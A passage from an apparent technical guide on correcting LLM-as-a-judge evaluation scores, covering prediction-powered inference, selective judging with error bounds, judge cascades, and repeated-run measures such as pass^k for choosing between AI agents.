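A bad judge still adds noise, however, and plain PPI can be less precise than the labels on their own. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

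estimate = average label + λ × (average verdict on the unlabelled answers − average verdict on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the labels. For pass/fail verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the most precise choice is

λ = n/(n + m) × x(1 − x) × J / [p(1 − p)]

where m is the number of labelled answers, n is the number of unlabelled ones, and x and p are again the true rate and the pass rate. For assistant A, λ is about 0.55. If the judge passed 72% of the unlabelled answers but only 70% of the labelled ones, the experts probably drew a slightly unlucky sample, and the estimate would rise from 66.7% to 66.7 + 0.55 × 2 = 67.8%.

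The weight λ is proportional to J, so an uninformative judge gets a weight of zero and the estimate uses only the labels. A perfect judge gets a weight of n/(n + m), which makes the estimate a plain average over all 1,150 answers. Because a team has to estimate λ from its own data, the method is guaranteed to do no worse than the labels alone only for large samples. With a few dozen labels, a badly estimated weight can add some noise.

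### Which correction is more precise, and when it fails

Chen and colleagues prove that, for large random samples and an imperfect judge, PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, and PPI a smaller one than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For assistant A, with 150 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled answers, the standard variance formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
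| Labels alone | ±7.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.7 points |
| PPI | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.2 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not the fact that 100 of A's 150 labelled answers were good. Maximum likelihood uses that fact too, because it estimates the true rate and both error rates together from all the data, and it matches PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also criticises corrections that estimate the error rates and then adjust the score, and develops a maximum likelihood method with added constraints.

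Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 contests each, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost useless. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent they never contained the true win rate.

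These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about as narrow as those of PPI++. The judges' error rates also seemed to vary with the opponent. GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when judging Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.14 when judging Claude against Qwen3-235B. With so few labels, part of that difference may be chance.

The ranking of the methods depends on the labelled answers being a random sample. If they aren't, Rogan-Gladen has an advantage because its formula requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI requires the average error to stay the same, and this changes with the share of good answers even if the judge doesn't change. For the shop's original calibration set, experts chose 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge passed 120 of the 200, so its average error on that set is 10 points. PPI would subtract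 those 10 points and estimate A at 60% and B at 64%, when the true figures are 66.7% and 73.3%.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. They fixed the true accuracy at 50% in the test set and varied it between 25% and 75% in the calibration set. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

PPI++ is better if the shop can label a fresh random sample of each assistant's answers. If it has to reuse an old calibration set with a different mix of good and bad answers, Rogan-Gladen is safer, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new assistant.

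### Correcting scores for ranked search results

Evaluating a search engine takes an extra step, because people and LLM judges rate single products while the quality measure describes a whole list. Precision@K, for instance, is the share of the top K results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI++ to this measure at Amazon. For each query, the judge gives every result a probability of being relevant. The method then averages Precision@K over all 2ᴷ possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant results (16 for the top four). For Precision@K, this equals the average of the K probabilities.

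*PRECISE* reports that, on a public set of shopping queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts to 30 labelled queries cut the standard error of Precision@4 from 4.45 to 3.50 points, a 21% reduction. Divekar (2026) repeats this figure in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. But another table in *PRECISE* gives a standard error of 4.45 for what seems to be the same setting, with 60,000 unlabelled queries, which would mean no reduction.

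Divekar and Majumder also used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' queries for an Indian shopping service. Version 1 translated mixed Hindi and English into English and fixed typing errors. Version 2 also kept Indian product terms such as "kurti". Labelling 100 queries took two hours of expert work, and the judge rated another 8,400. In a later experiment with real customers, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.07% and version 2 by 1.74%.

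Both papers report that the method identified the better version in advance, but the detailed estimates only partly support this. They include six comparisons, covering the top one, two and four results under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. The raw judge put version 2 ahead in all six, and the 100 labels alone put version 1 ahead in all six. The corrected estimates split three to three. The correction moved the judge's estimates in the right direction, but the labels alone gave a clearer answer. One likely reason is that the team set λ to 0.95, which gives the judge nearly as much influence as plain PPI does. A weight fitted to the judge's quality might have been lower.

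### Mapping numerical scores to outcomes

Many judges score on a scale that has no fixed relation to what a team cares about. A score of 80 may correspond to an expert rating of 0.7 or 0.5. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn the relation from a small labelled sample and then check whether it still holds for each new candidate.

They model the relation with isotonic regression, which fits the labels as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose answers scored 60, 70 and 80 have average expert ratings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, with the same number of answers at each score. Because the average rating drops at 70, the method pools the first two groups and assigns 0.45 to both. This prevents a few odd labels from making a higher score count against an answer, and it keeps the average over the labelled sample unchanged. Landesberg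 and Narayan recommend a two-stage version, in which a flexible model first combines the score with other features such as answer length. If the judge favours long answers too much, the mapping can discount length.

To evaluate a candidate, the team generates fresh answers, scores them with the judge, converts the scores and averages them. As in PPI, the team then corrects this average using the average error on labelled answers. The interval has to include the uncertainty from fitting the mapping to limited data, so Landesberg and Narayan refit the mapping on 2,000 random resamples of the data. In their tests, 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 runs, while the new intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

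A transport test then checks whether a mapping learned on one model also suits a new model. Experts label a small sample of the new model's answers, and the team compares each label with the value the mapping predicted. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the team must refit the mapping or make no claim about how good the new model is.

The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five versions of an assistant, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The mapping held for a near copy of the base model, a stronger model and one with a modified prompt. It failed for the unhelpful version, whose answers were on average 0.31 worse than predicted, and the test detected this. With labels on 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The average over all the sample sizes and label shares tested was 94%, a better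 guide to what another team could expect.

These results may overstate how well the method works in practice, for two reasons. The "expert" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows only that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's rankings, not human ones. Also, one of the five versions was deliberately unhelpful, so up to four of the ten pairs were probably easy to rank.

The experiment also supports generating fresh answers from each candidate. Landesberg and Narayan tried to avoid this step by reweighting old answers from the base model according to how likely the candidate was to write them. Those estimates ordered only 38% to 47% of pairs correctly, because the base model had rarely written the kind of answer that the other versions typically gave.

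The transport test has limited power when candidates are close. If B is no better than A but the judge passes 42% of B's bad answers, a mapping fitted on A would overrate B by about 2.5 points. A test with 100 labelled answers from B has a margin of error of about eight points, so it would usually miss this bias. The test also checks only the average, so a mapping that scores answers too high on one topic and too low on another can pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within bands of the predicted score, which requires more labels.

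### Calibrating a whole panel of judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that a team with several judges should usually keep the weak ones if it wants a trustworthy probability that one answer is better than another. "Calibrate" here refers narrowly to stated confidence.

On this view, a judge's errors are useful if they are predictable. If a judge is right on only 30% of comparisons, reversing its verdicts makes it as informative as one that is right on 70%. Li therefore weights each judge by log(a / (1 − a)), where a is its accuracy on labelled comparisons. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A curve, also fitted to labelled data, then adjusts the combined probability. With the correct weights and curve, adding a judge can never make the probabilities worse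 on average, because the method can ignore it. When labels are limited, adding a judge can still make them worse, because each weight is only an estimate.

Li compared full panels with smaller panels of the judges that were most accurate on the labelled half of the data, using four benchmarks and 38 to 174 judges. Li measured log-loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and penalises confident mistakes heavily. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 models had a log-loss of 0.006 after calibration, compared with 0.013 for the best five. On JudgeBench, the figures were 0.016 and 0.019. Without the final calibration step, keeping only the best five judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3% on JudgeBench and from 93.6% to 95.9% on the original RewardBench.

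The gains after calibration may be an artefact of how the study coded its data. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the panel's accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, and that of a simple majority vote from 70% to 100%. A curve that adjusts a single score barely changes the order of the items, so it can't add enough information about the answers to make a mediocre panel nearly perfect. It could still reach that accuracy if almost every item had the same correct label, because it would only have to predict that label every time. This explanation fits the calibrated probabilities, which were all above 0.8, and the description of the method, which seems to record each verdict as right or wrong rather than as a vote for one of the two answers.

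If so, the log-loss figures mostly measure how quickly the curve learned a constant, so they aren't evidence for keeping weak judges. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these figures, but a team that wants to rely on that argument should repeat the comparison on its own labels, with the better answer randomly coded as first or second.

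## Third view: let the judge decide only the cases where its error rate is bounded

A judge that makes too many mistakes overall may still be reliable on some cases. If a team can tell in advance which cases those are, it can let the judge decide them and pass the rest to a stronger judge or a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. JEV was right 55% of the time when its highest probability was below 0.6, hardly better than a coin flip, and 98% of the time when that probability was 1.

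Selective judging, the usual name for this approach, limits the errors in the individual verdicts that a team acts on.

### How selective judging works

The team first sets an error budget, the highest share of wrong verdicts it will accept among the cases the judge decides. It then sets a confidence threshold as follows:

1. Run the judge on the calibration set and record its verdict and its confidence for each item.
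2. Sort the items by confidence.
3. Start with a strict threshold. Count the judge's errors among the items at or above it, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the budget, and keep the last threshold that passed.
5. In use, accept the judge's verdict at or above that threshold and escalate every other case.

For k errors in n cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time:

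P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ 0.05

Suppose the refund shop has 500 labelled answers and a budget of 10%.

| Threshold | Cases decided | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Within budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 220 | 9 | 4.1% | 7.0% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 340 | 27 | 7.9% | 10.8% | No |
| 0.70 | 380 | 37 | 9.7% | 12.6% | No |

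The shop sets the threshold at 0.80, so the judge decides 60% of cases and experts decide the rest. If it looked only at the observed error rate, the shop would lower the threshold to 0.70, where the true error rate could be as high as 12.6%.

Trying many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed-sequence testing used here avoids this by going from strict to lenient thresholds and stopping at the first failure. It can select a threshold that exceeds the error budget only if the first such threshold it tests passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. With a budget of 10%, the first threshold in the sequence must cover at least 29 cases to pass, even if the judge makes no errors on them.

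The guarantee applies to the average error rate over the decided cases, so the judge may still be wrong more often on one type of question. It also holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper from the ICLR 2025 conference, applied this method to pairwise comparisons. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

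P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error budget and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails, 10% in their experiments.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but with a poor measure the judge must abstain on most cases. GPT-4-turbo was badly overconfident when judging chatbot answers, with an expected calibration error of about 0.22, whether the researchers used its probabilities or asked it to state its confidence. They therefore simulated annotators by prompting the judge up to five times, each time with a few preferences from a different person as examples. They averaged the resulting probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

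This cut the calibration error to 0.095 and raised the AUROC, the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, from 0.64 to 0.72. With random labels in the examples, the figures were still 0.113 and 0.71, so most of the gain probably came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

Jung and colleagues then built a cascade of judges. The small model Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5 judges the cases where Mistral's confidence is too low, and GPT-4 judges those where GPT-3.5's is too low as well. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade leaves the case undecided. The table shows how many cases each method decided and how often, across 1,000 random splits of the data, it met its target for agreement with people. Each split had 500 calibration labels.

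| Method | Summaries, 90% target: cases decided | Target met | Chatbot answers, 85% target: cases decided | Target met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold set by upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

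A threshold set by observed error missed the target about half the time. The cascade decided a similar share of cases and met the target at the rate guaranteed by the theory.

How much a cascade saves depends on the number of simulated annotators. With one simulated annotator and a target of 85%, the cascade decided 60.9% of the chatbot comparisons and cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. With five, it decided 63.2% but cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. At a target of 80%, a cascade with one simulated annotator decided 78% of cases for 22% of GPT-4's cost.

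The cases that the cascade left undecided were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority label 81.5% of the time on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. A single expert may therefore not be enough to settle the undecided cases.

*Trust or Escalate* also tested the guarantee on chatbots missing from the calibration set. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but at a target of 90% it decided 32% of cases instead of 48%. The researchers divided the chatbots at random, so the new ones were on average similar to the old. A much stronger or more unusual model would be a harder test.

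### Repeated runs on the same task

The upper bound above assumes that labelled cases are independent. This is often wrong for AI agents, because teams run them several times on each task, and runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the shop's 300 decided cases are ten runs on each of 30 refund scenarios, and all 18 errors come from two scenarios that the judge misreads. Another set of 30 scenarios might contain none like these, or four. If the shop repeatedly resamples 30 scenarios from its own set, with replacement, the error rate exceeds 10% in about 14% of the resampled sets. The shop therefore can't be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is within the 10% limit, even though the simple bound is 8.8%.

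Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this problem in seven collections of agent runs. In six of them, the correlation between outcomes on the same task was between 0.25 and 0.81. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the runs carry as much information as

number of runs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. One collection had 512 runs on 32 simple web tasks and a correlation of 0.80, which makes the divisor 1 + 15 × 0.80 = 13. Those 512 runs were worth about 39 independent ones.

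On this collection, with an error budget of 20%, the simple bound allowed the judge to decide 98% of the runs. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of resamples instead of the guaranteed 5%.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the 20% budget was too loose to require any skill from the judge. The agents succeeded on only 16% of these runs, so a judge that rejected every run would also have met the budget. The danger is real in principle, but this is the only clear case of it. The simple bound passed the same check on the other collections, and it almost never failed in simulations with a known true error rate.

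To account for the correlation, Gan and colleagues use a task-level bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks. They fix 40 thresholds in advance and test each one:

1. Draw as many tasks as the calibration set contains, with replacement, and keep all the runs of every task drawn.
2. Calculate the judge's error rate on the runs it would decide.
3. Repeat this many times and take the 99.875th percentile of the error rates. The percentile is so high because the 5% risk has to cover all 40 thresholds.
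4. Accept the threshold if that percentile is within the budget.

The team then uses the accepted threshold that lets the judge decide the most runs. The guarantee is approximate and improves with the number of tasks. In simulations with 20 or more tasks, the true error rate exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials. Methods with an exact guarantee did not let the judge decide any runs in any of the seven collections.

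With a budget of 10%, the judges could decide these shares of the runs:

| Judge | Web tasks | Tool-use tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, trained as a judge | 58.5% | 29.7% |
| Same model, untrained | 51.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0% |

A strong general model is therefore not necessarily a usable judge. Rescaling its confidence scores would not help, because the method uses only their order. On code repair, where success depended on tests hidden from the judge, no judge could decide any cases within the error bound.

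All the shares in the table are for rejections. At a budget of 10%, the judge could not be trusted to accept runs as successful in any collection. If a person needs six minutes to check a run, the rejections save 59 hours per thousand web runs and 30 hours per thousand tool-use runs. But accepting bad work is usually the more serious mistake at a promotion gate, and a person still has to check every run before accepting it.

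A team can roughly predict the share before it trains a judge. Across the seven collections, Gan and colleagues found that

share ≈ 1.08 × (1 − success rate) × (2 × AUROC − 1) − 0.05

where the AUROC is that of the untrained judge. For the web tasks, with a success rate of 26% and an AUROC of 0.90, this gives 58%. Seven collections are few for fitting such a formula, but it makes sense that a better agent leaves the judge fewer failures to reject.

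### What a cascade saves and where it fails

JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues had JEV judge each pair of answers in both orders, and let GPT-6 decide only if JEV's average confidence was below a threshold. For the first two rows of the table, they fixed the threshold at 0.9 using 96 other pairs. For the last row, they labelled 100 pairs from each of two new sets of tasks and chose a separate threshold for each set.

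| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Across the first two rows combined, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. But most of those pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV was as good as GPT-6. Because JEV was much weaker on the two new sets, the cascade saved only a quarter of the cost there, though it still matched GPT-6's accuracy.

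The rule for the new sets differs from the one in Jung and colleagues. It limits how much accuracy the team loses by not asking GPT-6 every time, and not how often the cascade is wrong. For each labelled pair, the team records d = 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. It then picks the cheapest threshold for which

average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

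so that it can be 95% confident of losing no more than two points. When Li and colleagues simulated this choice with about 100 labels, it lost more than two points in about 5% of trials, while a choice based on the observed loss alone did so in 40% to 50%.

Using a single threshold for different tasks can also be unsafe. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a threshold of 0.7 looked fine on a mixed sample. The same threshold then gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench.

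This approach depends on the cheap judge having low confidence when it is wrong. JEV often had high confidence in its errors when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, its error rate was 7.9% on such pairs, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. On open-ended answers without a reference text, JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence there had no relation to whether it was right, so no confidence threshold could separate its correct judgments from its errors.

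A cascade also cannot correct mistakes that both judges make. JEV made 75 errors on JudgeBench, and GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of those cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which Li and colleagues cite, reports a more worrying result for grading by rubric, where three cheap LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A cascade there saved money but was hardly more accurate than the best single judge.

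### Predicting single errors without labels

Judges on a panel can make the same mistakes, so it is risky to treat their agreement as a measure of confidence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) introduces SCUR, a score that estimates how likely a panel's majority verdict on a single item is to be wrong, without using ground-truth labels.

A statistical model first predicts each judge's answer from the answers of the other judges and from each judge's usual habits. SCUR then combines three warning signs. The first is uncertainty in the panel's overall preference (U). Another is a judge whose stated probability is itself uncertain or doesn't fit the prediction (C). The last is sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the answers (S). Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1 relative to other items, and

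risk = 1 − [(1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S)]^(1/3)

In one case, the panel split three to two for the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.79. In another, all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, but the model was extremely sensitive to changed conditions and the risk was 0.97.

Across five benchmarks, SCUR had an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler measure, the uncertainty in the panel's average probability. The panel was wrong on 14.7% of the items in the half that SCUR rated safest, compared with 17.4% in the half that the simpler measure rated safest and about 27% over all items. SCUR also did best on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed.

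These gains are modest, and SCUR ranks items by risk without bounding the error rate. A team could use it as the confidence measure in selective judging and use labels to set the threshold. But on chatbot comparisons, even the safest half had an error rate of 19.5%, so an error limit of 10% would leave the panel far fewer cases to decide.

### Letting the judge overrule a default only with evidence

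A team can also limit a judge without using its confidence. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) had a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, choose among four answers to the same question. They compared its choices with the first answer and with a majority vote, then restricted what the judge could overrule.

For questions about documents, the restricted rule keeps the majority answer by default. The judge's preferred answer replaces it only if the judge's answer appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer does not. If neither appears, a new answer that the system derives separately can replace the majority answer if the new one appears word for word. The judge can therefore replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only when the documents contain the exact wording of the wrong answer but not of the right one. However, the rule also rejects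 correct paraphrases.

| Method | 30 document questions | 300 document questions | 500 maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 13.3% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
| Majority vote | 20.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |
| Judge with full authority | 10.0% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
| Restricted rule | 26.7% | 17.3% | 58.2% |

On the 30-question set, which the researchers used only after fixing the rule, the judge with full authority did worse than both majority vote and taking the first answer. But the four percentages stand for only 4, 6, 3 and 8 correct answers, and the restricted rule's two-question lead over majority vote could easily be chance (p = 0.5). On the two larger sets, the judge with full authority did slightly better than majority vote, so the claim that full authority does harm rests on the smallest set.

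The evidence for the restricted rule is somewhat better. It did better on all three sets, and on the 30 questions it changed eight majority answers without making a correct one wrong. However, four of those eight changes used newly derived answers, not the judge's choice. For maths problems, the rule doesn't use the judge's preference and instead uses a separately calculated and checked result where possible. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having another source of answers, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from restricting the judge.

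### Wrong verdicts and wrong rankings

The main objection to this view is that a bound on wrong verdicts is not a bound on wrong rankings. Suppose the refund judge decides 60% of each assistant's answers and is wrong on 10% of those, while experts grade the rest correctly. If every mistake fails a good answer from A or passes a bad one from B, A's score is 6 points too low and B's is 6 points too high. B would then appear to lead by 12 points although the assistants are equally good, and the judge would still be within its budget. In general,

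largest false gap = 2 × share of cases the judge decides × its error rate

The problem is worse if a team drops the uncertain cases instead of escalating them. The ranking then depends on easy cases, but closely matched assistants may differ mainly on hard ones. Picking the best of four answers to one prompt has a similar problem, because the judge often gives several of them the same score. Gan and colleagues distinguish errors in single decisions from errors in an overall score.

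The best reply is that a team can also use the same formula to tell when a ranking is safe from judge error. If the shop escalates every uncertain case and B leads by more than 12 points, the judge's mistakes alone can't have created the lead, though chance in the sample still could have. For a 4-point lead to be safe in the same way, the error rate would have to stay below 4 / (2 × 0.60) = 3.3%, and showing that takes about 90 labelled cases with no errors.

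The worst case is also unlikely, because the judge usually makes some mistakes in favour of each assistant, and these partly cancel. To check this, a team can have experts label a random sample of the decided cases from each assistant, then correct the two scores as in the second view. Without that check, a lead smaller than the largest false gap is not enough reason to promote B.

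## Fourth view: choose by tests, repeated runs and cost, without a judge

A team can check some outputs without asking for anyone's opinion. It can run a program's tests to see whether they pass, or check a shop's database to see whether the shop made the right payment after a customer asked for a refund. On the fourth view, a judge isn't useful for choosing between candidates for such work. The tests already remove the candidates that fail, so a judge would only choose among candidates that all do the job. That choice may not matter, and using a judge would add expense and errors. A judge can also do worse than a majority vote, as a small judge did on 30 document questions.

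Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes checks written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. LLM judges handle open-ended answers better, but they cost more, vary between runs and need to be checked against human judgments. But coded checks can reject a good answer that the test's designers didn't anticipate. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

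### From passing candidates to a choice

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every candidate on tasks with known outcomes and drop those that fail the required checks.
2. Run each remaining candidate several times on every task and calculate its success rate for the task family.
3. Treat candidates as tied if their success rates differ by too little to matter.
4. Ship the cheapest of the tied candidates.

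This variant ranks the passing candidates by measured reliability and uses price only to break ties. A quicker variant skips steps 2 and 3 and ships the cheapest candidate that passes the checks. The quicker variant is reasonable when the candidates are single answers, such as several patches for the same bug, because the team ships exactly what it tested.

An agent that passes every test once may have been lucky, and could still fail on new requests. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will complete 20 different tasks without a failure about 12% of the time. If a team tries ten such agents, the chance that at least one does so is 73%. Repeated runs therefore matter more when a team tries more candidates.

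### Measuring success over repeated runs

The usual measure for repeated runs comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and changes a database of orders or flights. A program then scores the agent without a judge by comparing the final database with the only correct result and checking that the agent's replies contain the required information.

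Yao and colleagues defined pass^k ("pass hat k") as the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a shop where many customers make the same request and each needs the right result.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

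pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team then averages over tasks. For 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%, and pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success. Simply raising the measured rate to the fourth power would give 41%. That shortcut is too high on average, since a lucky sample raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

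In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on one try, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight tries, was only about 25%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found similar gaps among coding agents. They ran each agent ten times on 500 software problems and used tests to check whether each attempt had worked.

| Agent's model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@1 to the fifth power |
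| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The last column shows what pass^5 would be if every task were equally hard. The real figures are far higher because each agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this kind of variation can only make pass^k higher than the average score to the power of k. A team therefore can't work out an agent's consistency from its average score and has to repeat the runs.

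Repeated runs also protect against noise in the average itself. Across the 12 setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness in a model's choice of words, did not help. So an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be chance. Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least resources, so a team should test all its candidates under the same conditions.

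A more expensive model is not always more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times per task on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much more than reliability across these releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail. But an agent that fails every time also scores 1, so pass^k is the better measure for choosing a candidate.

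### When a difference counts as a tie

Suppose the shop wants an assistant that can issue refunds, and two candidates have passed its checks. One uses a large model and costs $0.50 per request, and the other uses a small model and costs $0.20. In 100 test runs on separate tasks, the large-model candidate succeeds 92 times and the small-model candidate 88 times. The difference is 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of

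1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100) ≈ 8 points

The large model may therefore be up to 12 points better or about 4 points worse, and the data cannot separate the two.

The two candidates may still differ. If their true success rates are 92% and 88% and all tasks are equally hard, the chance of four successes in a row on a task (pass^4) is 0.92⁴ = 72% for the first and 0.88⁴ = 60% for the second, a difference customers would notice. If each candidate instead always fails the same few tasks and always passes the rest, pass^4 stays at 92% and 88%.

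Statisticians have dealt with near-ties since the 1950s, when they compared crop varieties and medical treatments. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, showed how to calculate the number of observations needed for a chosen probability of a correct ranking. The experimenter must first choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain that this difference defines an "indifference zone", within which either choice is good enough. Without such a zone, the task may be impossible, because the difference between two candidates can be too small to detect in any realistic number of runs.

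Applied to two success rates p₁ and p₂, with d as the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of runs each candidate needs for a 95% chance of a correct choice is about

1.645² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For the shop, with d = 0.04, this gives about 300 runs. With 100 runs each, a candidate that is truly 4 points better would come out ahead about 83% of the time. So the result above is weak evidence for the large model, even though it isn't statistically significant by the usual test.

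The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest model that performs within one standard error of the best. The documentation for *oneSE*, in the statistics package caret, traces the rule to 1984 work by Breiman and colleagues. A team choosing between agents can use price instead of complexity. The large model's 92% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the small model would need at least 89.3% to replace it. Its 88% is too low, although the two models tie under the 95% margin of error.

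The rule has a mixed record. In simulations for *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021), the estimated standard error was sometimes wrong by 50% to 100%, and the rule often made predictions worse. The estimate was wrong because cross-validation reuses the same data, so this is less of a concern with separate test runs. The loss of accuracy matters more here, because any rule that prefers the cheaper of two similar candidates will sometimes reject the better one.

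A stricter approach requires evidence that the cheap candidate is not much worse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to declare the largest acceptable loss before seeing any data. The cheap candidate passes only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes a loss that large or larger, a result known as non-inferiority. With a limit of 3 points, the shop's small model fails because it may be 12 points worse. Even if both candidates succeeded 90% of the time, the shop would need nearly 1,600 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

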